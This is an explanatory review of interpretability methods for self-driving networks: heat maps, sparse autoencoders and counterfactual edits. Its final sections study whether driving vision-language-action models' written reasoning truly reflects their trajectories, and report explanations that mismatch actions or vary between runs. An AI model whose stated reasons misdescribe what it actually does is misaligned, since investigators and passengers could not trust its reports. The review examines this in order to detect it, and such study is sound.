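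Here w_f is the feature's weight and β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. In the earlier example, with β at 1, a gentle passenger would name braking with probability 0.71 and a brisk one with probability 0.35. If a passenger chooses B and names braking, the probability that they are gentle rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Without the reason, the computer needed two choices of B to reach that probability.

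Ten students answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without, and the researchers learned a separate reward from each set. In ten new scenes, the students preferred the trajectory produced by the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it as closer to what they wanted. But each question with a reason required two answers, so a fairer comparison would have allowed about twice as many questions without reasons.

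Asking for reasons may also have improved people's choices. In a pilot study, choices were much more consistent when people also had to name a feature. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been easier because the algorithm picked trajectories that differed in only a few features. The students also said the questions helped them understand how the car worked, with an average rating of 5.9 out of 7.

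*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets users ask for more or less of a named quality. In its lane-change task, the qualities were how sharply the car steers and how far ahead of the following car it is when it starts to move over. The system first learns from about 200 labelled clips to score each quality, then trains a reward that accepts a target score for each. Each request for more or less halves the remaining range of scores, so three requests can distinguish eight levels.

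The researchers chose 20 target behaviours at random and counted how much feedback it took to get close to each one. The best version reached all 20 lane-change targets after about three rounds of feedback on average. Learning from ordinary comparisons also reached all of them, but needed an average of 162 answers. The 200 clips are extra work, though every later user benefits from them. The method had more trouble with extreme behaviour. For example, it could not increase the distance to the following car when the steering was very gentle.

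These targets were known settings, whereas a real passenger may not know whether an uncomfortable lane change was too sharp or too late. People can read the controls in this design but not the reward behind them, which is still a neural network. The design therefore makes personalisation easier but does not explain how the car chooses its actions.

### What named features leave out

People cannot always name what they like about a ride. For example, Katz and colleagues' neural network learned a feature that captured something their hand-written features had missed. Guan and colleagues accept this limit and let the network handle the parts of a behaviour that are hard to describe. Engineers could also add more named features, such as smoothness measured over several seconds, but each one makes a weighted sum or a tree longer.

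The values of named features also depend on what the car perceives. Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h, 51 metres behind another. The gap is 2.04 seconds, so the illustrative tree gives a reward of 0.68. If the camera system underestimates the distance by 5%, the measured gap is 1.94 seconds and the reward drops to −0.89. The tree would still be easy to read, but its explanation, that the car was following too closely, would be false.

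A similar problem affected RESPOND on the highD recordings. It calculates risk mainly from each vehicle's front point, so it doesn't fully account for the length of lorries. An investigator can at least find this kind of error by comparing a recorded distance with the video. An end-to-end policy may have no recorded distance to check, because the network doesn't have to calculate one.

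## What do heat maps and internal features reveal about a driving network?

Engineers can examine a trained driving network even when they cannot read its policy as a formula or a tree. They can trace its output back to the camera image, or change the image and compare the planned trajectories. They can also analyse the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between the image and the trajectory.

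### How a heat map is made

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how much it affects an output such as the brake command. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes this method and several refinements.

The gradient can miss the most important object in the scene. Suppose the brake command depends on the brightness x of the brake lights ahead through the formula min(1, 2x), and x is 1. The car is already braking fully, so a small change in brightness has no effect and the gradient is zero. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real image:

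importance = (x − baseline) × average gradient between the baseline and x

In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the importance is 1 × 1 = 1, and the method attributes all the braking to the brake lights.

Grad-CAM takes feature maps from a late layer of the network and weights each one by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that map. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In transformer networks, engineers can also plot the attention weights, which set how much information flows from each patch of the image. The network already computes these weights, so they are easy to extract, but later layers may not use the information.

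All these maps show where in the image the relevant information may be, but not how the network has interpreted it. If a map highlights a traffic light, the network may have detected a red light, a green light or just a junction. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) also point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a network may respond to weather or lighting, which have no particular location, or to the car's speed, which is not in the image. In one network they studied, the image-processing layers tended to produce strong highlights in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal. The road ahead is usually in the centre too, so this artefact could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

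### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training.

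After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Someone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

The 2018 experiments used image classifiers, not driving policies, and a later paper disputed how general the result is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, so the method may be more useful than the 2018 result suggests. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network's training, not that the map is correct, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

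### Training for more varied maps

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy so that its feature maps would respond to different parts of the image. They started with TCP, an end-to-end policy with one front camera, and added a term to its training loss. The term scales the values in each feature map to add up to at most 1, takes the highest value across all maps at each position and sums these values. Training increases this sum. If two equally active maps each respond to a single spot, the sum is 1 if the spots are the same and 2 if they are different.

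On the LAV benchmark, a set of test routes in the CARLA simulator, the policy's average driving score rose from 53.10 to 61.87 and its route completion from 88% to 98%. However, the researchers also used this benchmark to choose the new term's weight, and with four of the six weights they tried, the policy scored lower than the original.

The public CARLA Leaderboard is a stricter test because its 100 routes are secret. The policy scored 70.74 there, about 12 points more than the researchers' own copy of TCP, and came fourth among 31 entries. It also completed more of its routes than any of the other leading entries. Its infraction score was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Four of the five other leading entries scored better on this measure, although the abstract presents the policy's lower score as a further advantage.

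The evidence for better interpretability is weaker. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made their heat maps with EigenCAM, which shows the dominant pattern of activity in a layer but not whether that activity affects the steering. In one simulated town, the highlighted area covered an average of 33% of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 8% with the original policy. Yet only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on these objects, both before and after the change. These averages suggest that the highlighted area grew about fourfold, and a larger area would tend to cover more of any object. Its overlap with the road surface also rose, from 0.02 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps therefore don't establish that the policy drove better because it made more use of hazards in the image.

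### Misleading cues

A policy that imitates people can match their recorded driving while relying on the wrong cue, such as the car's own speed. One consequence is the "inertia problem", which researchers had described by 2019. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that a policy trained by imitation tends to keep the car stationary once it has stopped. Some policies need an extra rule to make the car creep forward.

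The same shortcut can produce good test results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which a car's past motion alone was enough to do well on open-loop benchmarks. A heat map of the camera image cannot show that a network relies on past motion, because speed is a separate input. The map may still look convincing, because researchers often rescale each map to its own strongest value, which makes the brightest pixels stand out however little they affect the plan.

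Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the internal features of their own network depended on the image. The network receives an image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They combined each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and two motion histories, one of a stationary car and the other of a car moving steadily at about 6 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the car's past motion.

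The features therefore contain more than a copy of the route and speed. The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on the inputs the researchers chose. If both histories had shown a moving car, the image's share would probably have been larger. The test also measured variation inside the network rather than in the planned trajectory.

### Changing one thing in the image

Researchers can test whether an object affects the plan by editing it in the image and running the network again. The edited image, called a counterfactual image, shows the same scene with one difference. Gagvani and colleagues had a vision-language model suggest a suitable edit for each scene and an image generator make it. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edit turned a green traffic light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145 and added a stop sign in 46. The car's past motion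 and route instruction stayed the same.

In one example, the red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. This is more informative than a heat map with a bright spot on the light, because it shows that the light's colour affects the plan. In another example, a new stop sign shortened the planned path.

The edits sometimes change more than one thing. When the generator added a stop sign to one scene, it also warped the surroundings and deleted some parked cars, and any of these changes could have affected the plan. Other edits were irrelevant, such as adding a pedestrian on the pavement well away from the car's path. In one scene, the planned path shortened only slightly even though the new stop sign was clearly visible. An engineer would want to investigate a case like this, since the network may respond poorly to stop signs, or the artificial sign may differ from real ones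 in a way that affects the network's response.

Gagvani and colleagues show examples of successful and failed edits but do not report how often a red light made the car stop, so it's hard to judge how reliably the network responds to traffic lights. Researchers can also remove objects from images to test a VLA model's written reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoders

Counterfactual images show that an object affects the plan, but not how the network represents it. The activations are difficult to interpret directly because each number usually contributes to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features:

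x ≈ Dz

Here x is the list of activations, each column of D is one feature's activation pattern, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Training makes Dz as close as possible to x while keeping most entries of z at zero, for example by retaining only the largest few.

Suppose a network has two activations, and the autoencoder has learned three features: "car ahead" with the pattern (1, 0), "red light" with (0, 1) and "cyclist" with (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can decompose them into a cyclist with strength 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Two activations can therefore represent three features, as long as few are present at once. But a car ahead with strength 1.2 and a red light with strength 1.6 would produce the same activations. The autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would identify a cyclist, which may be wrong.

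A close match between x and Dz does not prove that the features are the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best, TopK, recovered 43%.

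The researchers also trained autoencoders on language model activations while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These versions did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be interpreted and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well they could be used to edit the model's output. Driving networks may give different results, but a driving study that reports only such scores has not ruled out the same problem.

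### From features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two driving networks, GTRS and iPad, which both propose many trajectories, score them and choose the best. They inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring module, where each proposed trajectory has its own list of activations. The scores then depend on the reconstructed activations, so changing a feature can change which trajectory the car follows.

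The researchers trained a dozen autoencoders on activations from GTRS. They preferred a medium-sized TopK version with 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once. It reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations. Larger versions spread information about the car's speed and route over more features, and the researchers worried that these versions would memorise particular recordings.

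An autoencoder only numbers its features, so people have to work out what each one represents. Motzkus and Bernhard used four methods:

- They looked at the scenes in which a feature was most active.
- They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other vehicles and a third to straight roads.
- They made a heat map for a single feature, showing which pixels contributed to its effect on the chosen trajectory.
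- They removed an input, such as one camera, and checked which features changed.

With the last method, removing the rear camera didn't change iPad's features at all, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the network's output back to that camera. They suggest that the network could do well on its training data without the rear view. The scoring rules may be part of the reason, because NAVSIM doesn't normally penalise a car for being hit from behind. On the road, a car that doesn't use its rear camera could merge in front of a vehicle that is approaching too fast to stop. An engineer who saw the camera in the list of inputs might assume that the network was using it.

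A feature can be strongly active without favouring the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was very active, but it lowered the score of the trajectory the network selected, which went straight on. The feature's activity shows that the network detected a possible left turn, but we need its contribution to the score to see how this affected the choice.

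GTRS has a separate output for each part of the NAVSIM score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. To link features to these outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard first used gradients to find promising features. They then replaced each of these features with its average value and measured the change in each output f:

effect of feature i = average of |f(z) − f(z with feature i set to its average)|

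Features for a car ahead affected every output. Some of these links make sense, since a car in front limits progress and creates a risk of collision. For trajectories likely to hit that car, the features had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs, as they should.

One of the "car ahead" features also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, because a car close in front often means a junction or traffic light is nearby. This is another misleading cue, and a heat map would probably not have exposed it, since a highlighted car looks like a sensible thing for a driving policy to use. But the analysis used only the ten scenes where each feature was most active, so it does not show how often the cue leads to a wrong decision.

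### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They chose feature 177, which had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and scored the resulting trajectories on NAVSIM, where the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | All features kept | Three features removed |
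|---|---|---|
| Overall score (extended version) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Margin before a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, but adding the autoencoder had first lowered it. The original GTRS network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the improvement over it was 0.069.

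Inserting a different autoencoder could also raise the score. A version with 1,024 features, 128 of them active at once, scored 0.552 with no features removed, which is 0.028 above the original network, or about 40% of the improvement from removing the three features. Another version scored only 0.418, although it reproduced 98% of the variation in the activations. GTRS therefore seems very sensitive to small changes at this point in the network, and some of them improve its score by luck.

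Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the obvious control, which is to remove three random features many times and see how often the score rises as much. They also don't state which scenes they used to choose their three features. If those included the evaluation scenes, the gain is probably smaller on new scenes.

The paper also doesn't say what the three features represent. The researchers selected them for their effect on the scores, so the experiment shows that the network drives better without them but not what had been wrong. The fall in progress may explain the improvement, because a car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Any edit that made GTRS more cautious might have had a similar effect. Comparing the edited network with a version of the original that gives progress less weight would help settle this.

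### Names and effects

If a feature's name explains its role, changing the feature should have the effect the name suggests. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on their own network. They found the features that responded most strongly when they edited a red light, stop sign or pedestrian into the image, then increased each feature directly and measured the change in braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

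Naming a feature after the scenes in which it is most active can be misleading. Increasing feature 137, the strongest braking feature, made the car brake harder, on average, in all 64 scenes tested. But it belongs to a group of features that are most active when the car is driving fast and straight, so an engineer who named it after those scenes might expect it to keep the car moving.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) included random controls in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, a study of models that both predict how a scene will develop and plan a trajectory. Each feature in the study is a small group of directions, so it can vary in kind as well as in strength. They selected 16 simulated crashes and searched for edits that would prevent them, then tested the edits in three runs with different random noise. In all three runs, 11 of the edits prevented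 an at-fault collision, but only six of those also passed every check on driving quality.

In one case, the car was about to hit a truck. Adding a chosen direction within a car-related feature slowed the car down in time, but three random directions within the same feature did not. In another case, removing a road-related feature prevented a crash, but so did one of three random changes to that feature.

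The first result is weaker evidence that the feature represents cars than it appears, because the researchers had fitted the chosen direction on another scene specifically to slow the car down. It would therefore be expected to do this better than a random direction. It also slowed the car when they applied it only to parts of the image away from the truck. The edit was more than ten times as large as the original activations, which may have put the network in a state that never occurs in normal driving. The experiment therefore gives engineers a way to slow the car down, but they can learn much less from it about why the car was going to crash.

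### Features as a style control

An engineer could use a feature to adjust driving style without fully understanding the feature. Removing the three features from GTRS made the car more cautious, and halving them might produce a milder change. If so, a passenger could adjust the driving style with a slider that scales a few features, and the network would not need to be retrained.

Motzkus and Bernhard did not test this with passengers. A lower progress score might mean a calmer ride or pointless hesitation, and the scores do not distinguish between the two. The features would also be a poor way to offer a faster style, because restoring them would raise progress from 0.538 to 0.638 but lower the collision score from 0.972 to 0.918.

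## Does a driving model's written reasoning explain what it does?

A VLA model writes its own explanation in ordinary language, so a passenger or crash investigator can understand it without working out what an internal feature represents. For example, Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of VLA models, might write "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" and then plan a path around the truck. But that sentence can be right about the truck and match the path without having influenced the path. The part of the model that writes and the part that plans both have access to the camera images, so each could respond to the truck independently.

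Only a causal test can rule this out. Several teams ran such tests in 2026 by changing the text while keeping the images fixed. Their conclusions about Alpamayo range from the text having a strong influence to it having none.

### How Alpamayo produces text and a trajectory

Alpamayo has two main parts, a vision-language model that writes the text and an "action expert" that plans the trajectory. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, an overview from August 2026, gives their sizes. In Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia has since renamed Alpamayo 1 Nano, and in Alpamayo 1.5, the language model has about 8 billion parameters and the action expert about 2 billion. In Alpamayo 2 Super, they have 32 billion and 2.3 billion. All three versions work in the same way:

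1. The model converts the camera images, the car's recent motion and any written instruction into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. By default, the two smaller versions use four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds.
2. The language model adds its reasoning, one token at a time. Nvidia calls this text the Chain of Causation, because it is meant to link a driving decision to its causes.
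3. For every token, each layer of the language model stores a key and a value. The key helps later steps find relevant tokens, and the value holds the information they retrieve.
4. The action expert, a diffusion model, generates a series of accelerations and curvatures. These give 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

The text can affect the trajectory because the action expert uses the stored keys and values. But *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that these keys and values also cover the images, motion history and instruction. The design does not require the action expert to use the text.

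Ordinary training does little to settle how much a model's written reasoning should affect its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes a dataset of driving scenes with explanations that software and people produced together. The explanation normally agrees with the images and the recorded driving, so the action expert rarely has to learn whether to follow the explanation or the images when they conflict.

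Other models connect text and trajectory differently. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compare several designs:

| Model | How the text can reach the trajectory |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | One network writes the text and then the movements, so every movement can depend on the earlier text |
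| Alpamayo | The action expert retrieves information from the text, images and motion history |
| ORION | The language model answers questions about the scene and condenses everything into one internal token, which guides a separate planner |
| OmniDrive | The planner does not receive the generated text |

In OmniDrive, the text cannot influence the trajectory. In the other three, it may or may not, so researchers have to test them.

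The smaller models that Nvidia derives from Alpamayo for use in cars might connect text and trajectory differently, so the results below may not apply to them.

### Swapping the text in a simulator

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) replaced the text in ORION and two versions of Alpamayo while holding the images, the car's motion and the random noise fixed. They first removed each model's own text and put it back. Alpamayo's trajectories stayed exactly the same and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres, so the replacement procedure itself had almost no effect.

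The test on ORION took a text that the model had produced as the car braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. A second version scrambled the words of that text, and a third replaced the text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appears in all of ORION's texts on that route.

| Inserted text | Average change in the distance planned for the next 3 seconds | Steps with a shorter path |
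|---|---|---|
| Original text | −0.437 m | 81.9% |
| Same words in random order | −0.429 m | 81.4% |
| "Depicts" repeated | −0.846 m | 90.4% |

The original text described a clear road with one car in the distance and recommended keeping the current speed. In further runs, texts with instructions to stop for a pedestrian, an animal or a red light lengthened the planned path by about 0.2 metres. When ORION drove with the pedestrian text, it averaged 8.17 m/s instead of 6.45 m/s. The number of words also affected the planned path. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened it by 0.23 metres, and 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.7 metres. The text clearly affects ORION's driving, but not through the meaning of the words.

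Without these tests, ORION would have seemed to explain itself better than Alpamayo. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed was compatible with its planned action. ORION's intentions and actions agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. The researchers attribute such low figures to timing, because Alpamayo brakes early and is already crawling while its text still calls for slowing down.

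Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the empty street, a text about a stationary car blocking the lane shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by an average of 0.391 metres. A text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.346 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When the researchers let the model drive with the text about the stationary car, the effect accumulated because each new plan started at a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own text.

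These tests took place in CARLA, whose artificial images differ from the real video on which Nvidia trained Alpamayo. If the model interpreted these images poorly, its driving may have depended more on the text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the Alpamayo effect sizes as upper limits. The ORION results do not have this problem, because ORION's training data came from CARLA.

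### Changing the decision in real scenes

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. They tested Alpamayo and AutoVLA on 349 events from Nvidia's public dataset, and ORION and AutoVLA on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. They changed the decision in each model's text by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a template, or substituting a decision from another scene. They also deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

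A model may react to any change in wording, even if the meaning stays the same. For each scene, the researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = shift caused by the edit − shift caused by a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between the new trajectory and the original one. The table gives the shift caused by each edit as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

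| Model and data | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia data | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia data | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia data | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes in meaning. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing the decision, and the same was true on DriveLM. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which fits the results with scrambled words.

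Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed the trajectory hardly more than rewording it did. The action expert apparently relies mostly on the images and the car's motion, so the model's own text adds little, although a false text can still shift the trajectory. In ordinary driving, the text may therefore be closer to a parallel account of the decision than a step in making it. An earlier study that Manalu and colleagues cite reached a similar view by training models with and without written reasoning. It found that planning could remain strong without the text, which its authors described as a "byproduct".

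Manalu and colleagues also used counterfactual images, editing out the object given as the reason for the manoeuvre in each model's text. The new text never described the missing object as present, so the text does depend on the camera images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory barely changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

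### Why results for the same model differ

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the most negative conclusion in *CausalDriveBench*, that text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory. This result comes from one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers inserted five conflicting explanations, including a red light that required emergency braking and instructions to turn left or right. The plotted trajectories stayed together, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's motion from the model.

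| Study | Driving data | Inserted text | Comparison | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Two empty routes in CARLA | Invented obstacles or a clear road | The model's own text, put back | Path 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter over two seconds for obstacles |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 real events from Nvidia's dataset | Changed decisions | A paraphrase and blanked cameras | 14.5% to 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
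| Chembu and colleagues | One real scene from the nuScenes dataset | Five conflicting explanations | Plots of the trajectories | No visible effect |

The single scene is the weakest evidence of the three. A shift of half a metre would be hard to see on a plot. Chembu and colleagues also supplied front, side and rear views at two frames per second, while Alpamayo 1.5 normally receives ten per second and no rear view. They don't report reinserting the model's own text as a control. With the images and motion hidden, the inserted text should have been almost the only remaining information about what to do. If the trajectory still didn't change, the text may never have reached the action expert.

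A larger test in *CausalDriveBench* also makes a complete disconnect between text and trajectory less likely. The researchers asked each model to plan for up to 1,000 imagined changes to a scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 34% of cases and clearly changed in the right way in 16.8%. The imagined changes were described in the question rather than in the model's own reasoning, and some of the other trajectory changes may have been random. Still, the model seems able to act on text, though not reliably.

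The two larger studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. But shortening the path by 0.39 metres over two seconds corresponds to braking at only about 0.2 m/s², whereas a firm stop at 3 m/s² would shorten it by 6 metres. The effect in CARLA was statistically strong because it was large compared with the normal variation between steps, and it accumulated into a large effect on the road.

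In the KAIST study, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, and its end point by 2.1 metres. Whether this is small depends on the decision. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, but only 32 if it brakes evenly to a stop in that time, so fully following a change from "keep going" to "stop" would move the end point by 32 metres. A change from nudging left to nudging right might move it only a metre or two. Manalu and colleagues average over both kinds of decision, so the trajectory may follow some changes closely and others hardly at all.

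Blanking the cameras is also a severe comparison, because a model that uses its text properly might still depend much more on its camera images. The best reading of the three studies is that Alpamayo 1.5's text has a real but limited influence, which probably grows when the images are hard to interpret.

### Does the text describe the right path?

Text can influence a trajectory and still describe it wrongly. Manalu and colleagues collected scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, then checked which side of the car's starting direction the trajectory ended on.

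| Model | Data | Trajectories that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | Nvidia | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Nvidia | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 71 of 155 (46%) |

Alpamayo's results are no better than chance. But the test may be unfair to it, because Alpamayo's stated action is often a nudge, which is a small sideways move, and a bend in the road can move the car further sideways than the nudge does. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that travels 64 metres ends up about 4 metres to the left of its starting direction. If it also nudged half a metre to the right, as stated, it would still end up to the left, and the test would count a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories on DriveLM typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were proper turns. Measuring movement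 relative to the lane would be fairer.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, found the opposite for Alpamayo-R1 on the same public dataset. They ran the model three times on each of 100 clips, and every nudge it announced matched its trajectory. The two studies used different clips and defined a match differently, so the disagreement may be due more to the measures than to the model.

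Announced stops did worse, with the trajectory failing the researchers' test for a stop in 37.9% of cases. Passengers who expect the car to stop by itself may not press the brake. However, the car passed the test only if it was almost stationary by the end of the trajectory. A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h at 1.5 m/s² needs about nine seconds to stop, so some failures may have been stops still in progress.

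### Does the text describe the right scene?

Mayumu and colleagues' headline result is that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning was only 42.5% faithful. This figure is the average of an action score, 49.6%, and an object score, 35.3%. The object score divides the number of objects that the text correctly names by the number that are either in the text or relevant to the scene:

object score = objects correctly named / objects named or relevant

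Alpamayo writes a single sentence about the cause of its decision, so the measure penalises it for leaving out objects irrelevant to that decision. For example, if the text correctly names the car ahead as the reason for slowing down, but a pedestrian is standing on the pavement and another car is in the next lane, the score is one out of three.

*CausalDriveBench* distinguishes between things that affect what the car does now, such as a green light, things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at the crossing, and things that probably won't, such as a car parked off to the side. A good explanation should name the light and might mention the pedestrian. Mayumu and colleagues instead counted any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side as relevant, so some of their 94 "missed pedestrians" may not have been dangers. In 98.1% of the cases where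 the text mentioned a car ahead, there was one.

The explanation often differed when only the random seed changed, which is more worrying for an investigator. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three runs did not all produce the same text. Some of these differences may be only in wording, but someone who reran the model after a crash could get a different explanation from the one the car had recorded.

The researchers also blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 83.4% of 265 usable runs, and the researchers count these runs as faithful. That label is too generous, because the text and trajectory could have changed for different reasons, and the new text might not describe the new path. In another 14.3%, the trajectory changed but the text stayed the same, so anyone relying on the text would not have noticed the change.

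*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on a much larger scale, with 1,996 driving scenarios and eight kinds of image corruption, such as sensor noise. Trajectories shifted 5.3 times as far when the text changed as when it did not, according to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). This suggests that a sudden change in the text could serve as a warning that the trajectory has become unreliable. It does not show that the change in text caused the shift, because heavy noise could disrupt both.

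### Rewarding agreement between text and action

Nvidia's remedy is to reward agreement between text and trajectory during reinforcement learning. According to Chembu and colleagues, the reward combines the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action, and the quality of the trajectory. They add that Nvidia included the consistency reward because, in its own tests, rewarding good reasoning alone made the trajectories worse.

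According to Nvidia, reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo-R1's reasoning quality by 45% and its consistency by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Nvidia has not published how it measured consistency.

The publicly downloadable version of Alpamayo-R1 does not seem to include this improvement. Manalu and colleagues report that Nvidia trained the released model only on examples, without reinforcement learning. Mayumu and colleagues' poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the consistency reward works. Nvidia's catalogue page, *alpamayo 1 5 10b* (2026), confirms that Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, was trained with reinforcement learning. For Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia's overview describes the general training method but does not state whether the released model went through reinforcement learning.

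Comparing the two smaller versions gives some idea of the benefit. Nguyen and colleagues say that inserted text affects Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1, but their averages suggest a wider range, from less than twice as strongly for the instruction to accelerate to about eight times for the pedestrian. In the KAIST study, the effect of negating the decision rose from 3.1% of the effect of blanking the cameras in Alpamayo-R1 to 18.3% in Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language model, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. Its trajectories were no more likely than Alpamayo-R1's to end on the stated side.

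The reward may make a model worse at answering questions about causes. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 such questions about driving scenes. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model on which Nvidia built Alpamayo 1.5, answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. OpenREAD, another driving model trained with reinforcement learning, has a reward that grades answers separately from the trajectory. It scored only 2.3 points lower than its general-purpose counterpart.

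Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward tied Alpamayo's reasoning to typical driving and made it worse at answering questions about unusual situations. This is plausible, but they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. They also marked answers wrong when their software could not interpret them, so part of the decline could be due to the answer format.

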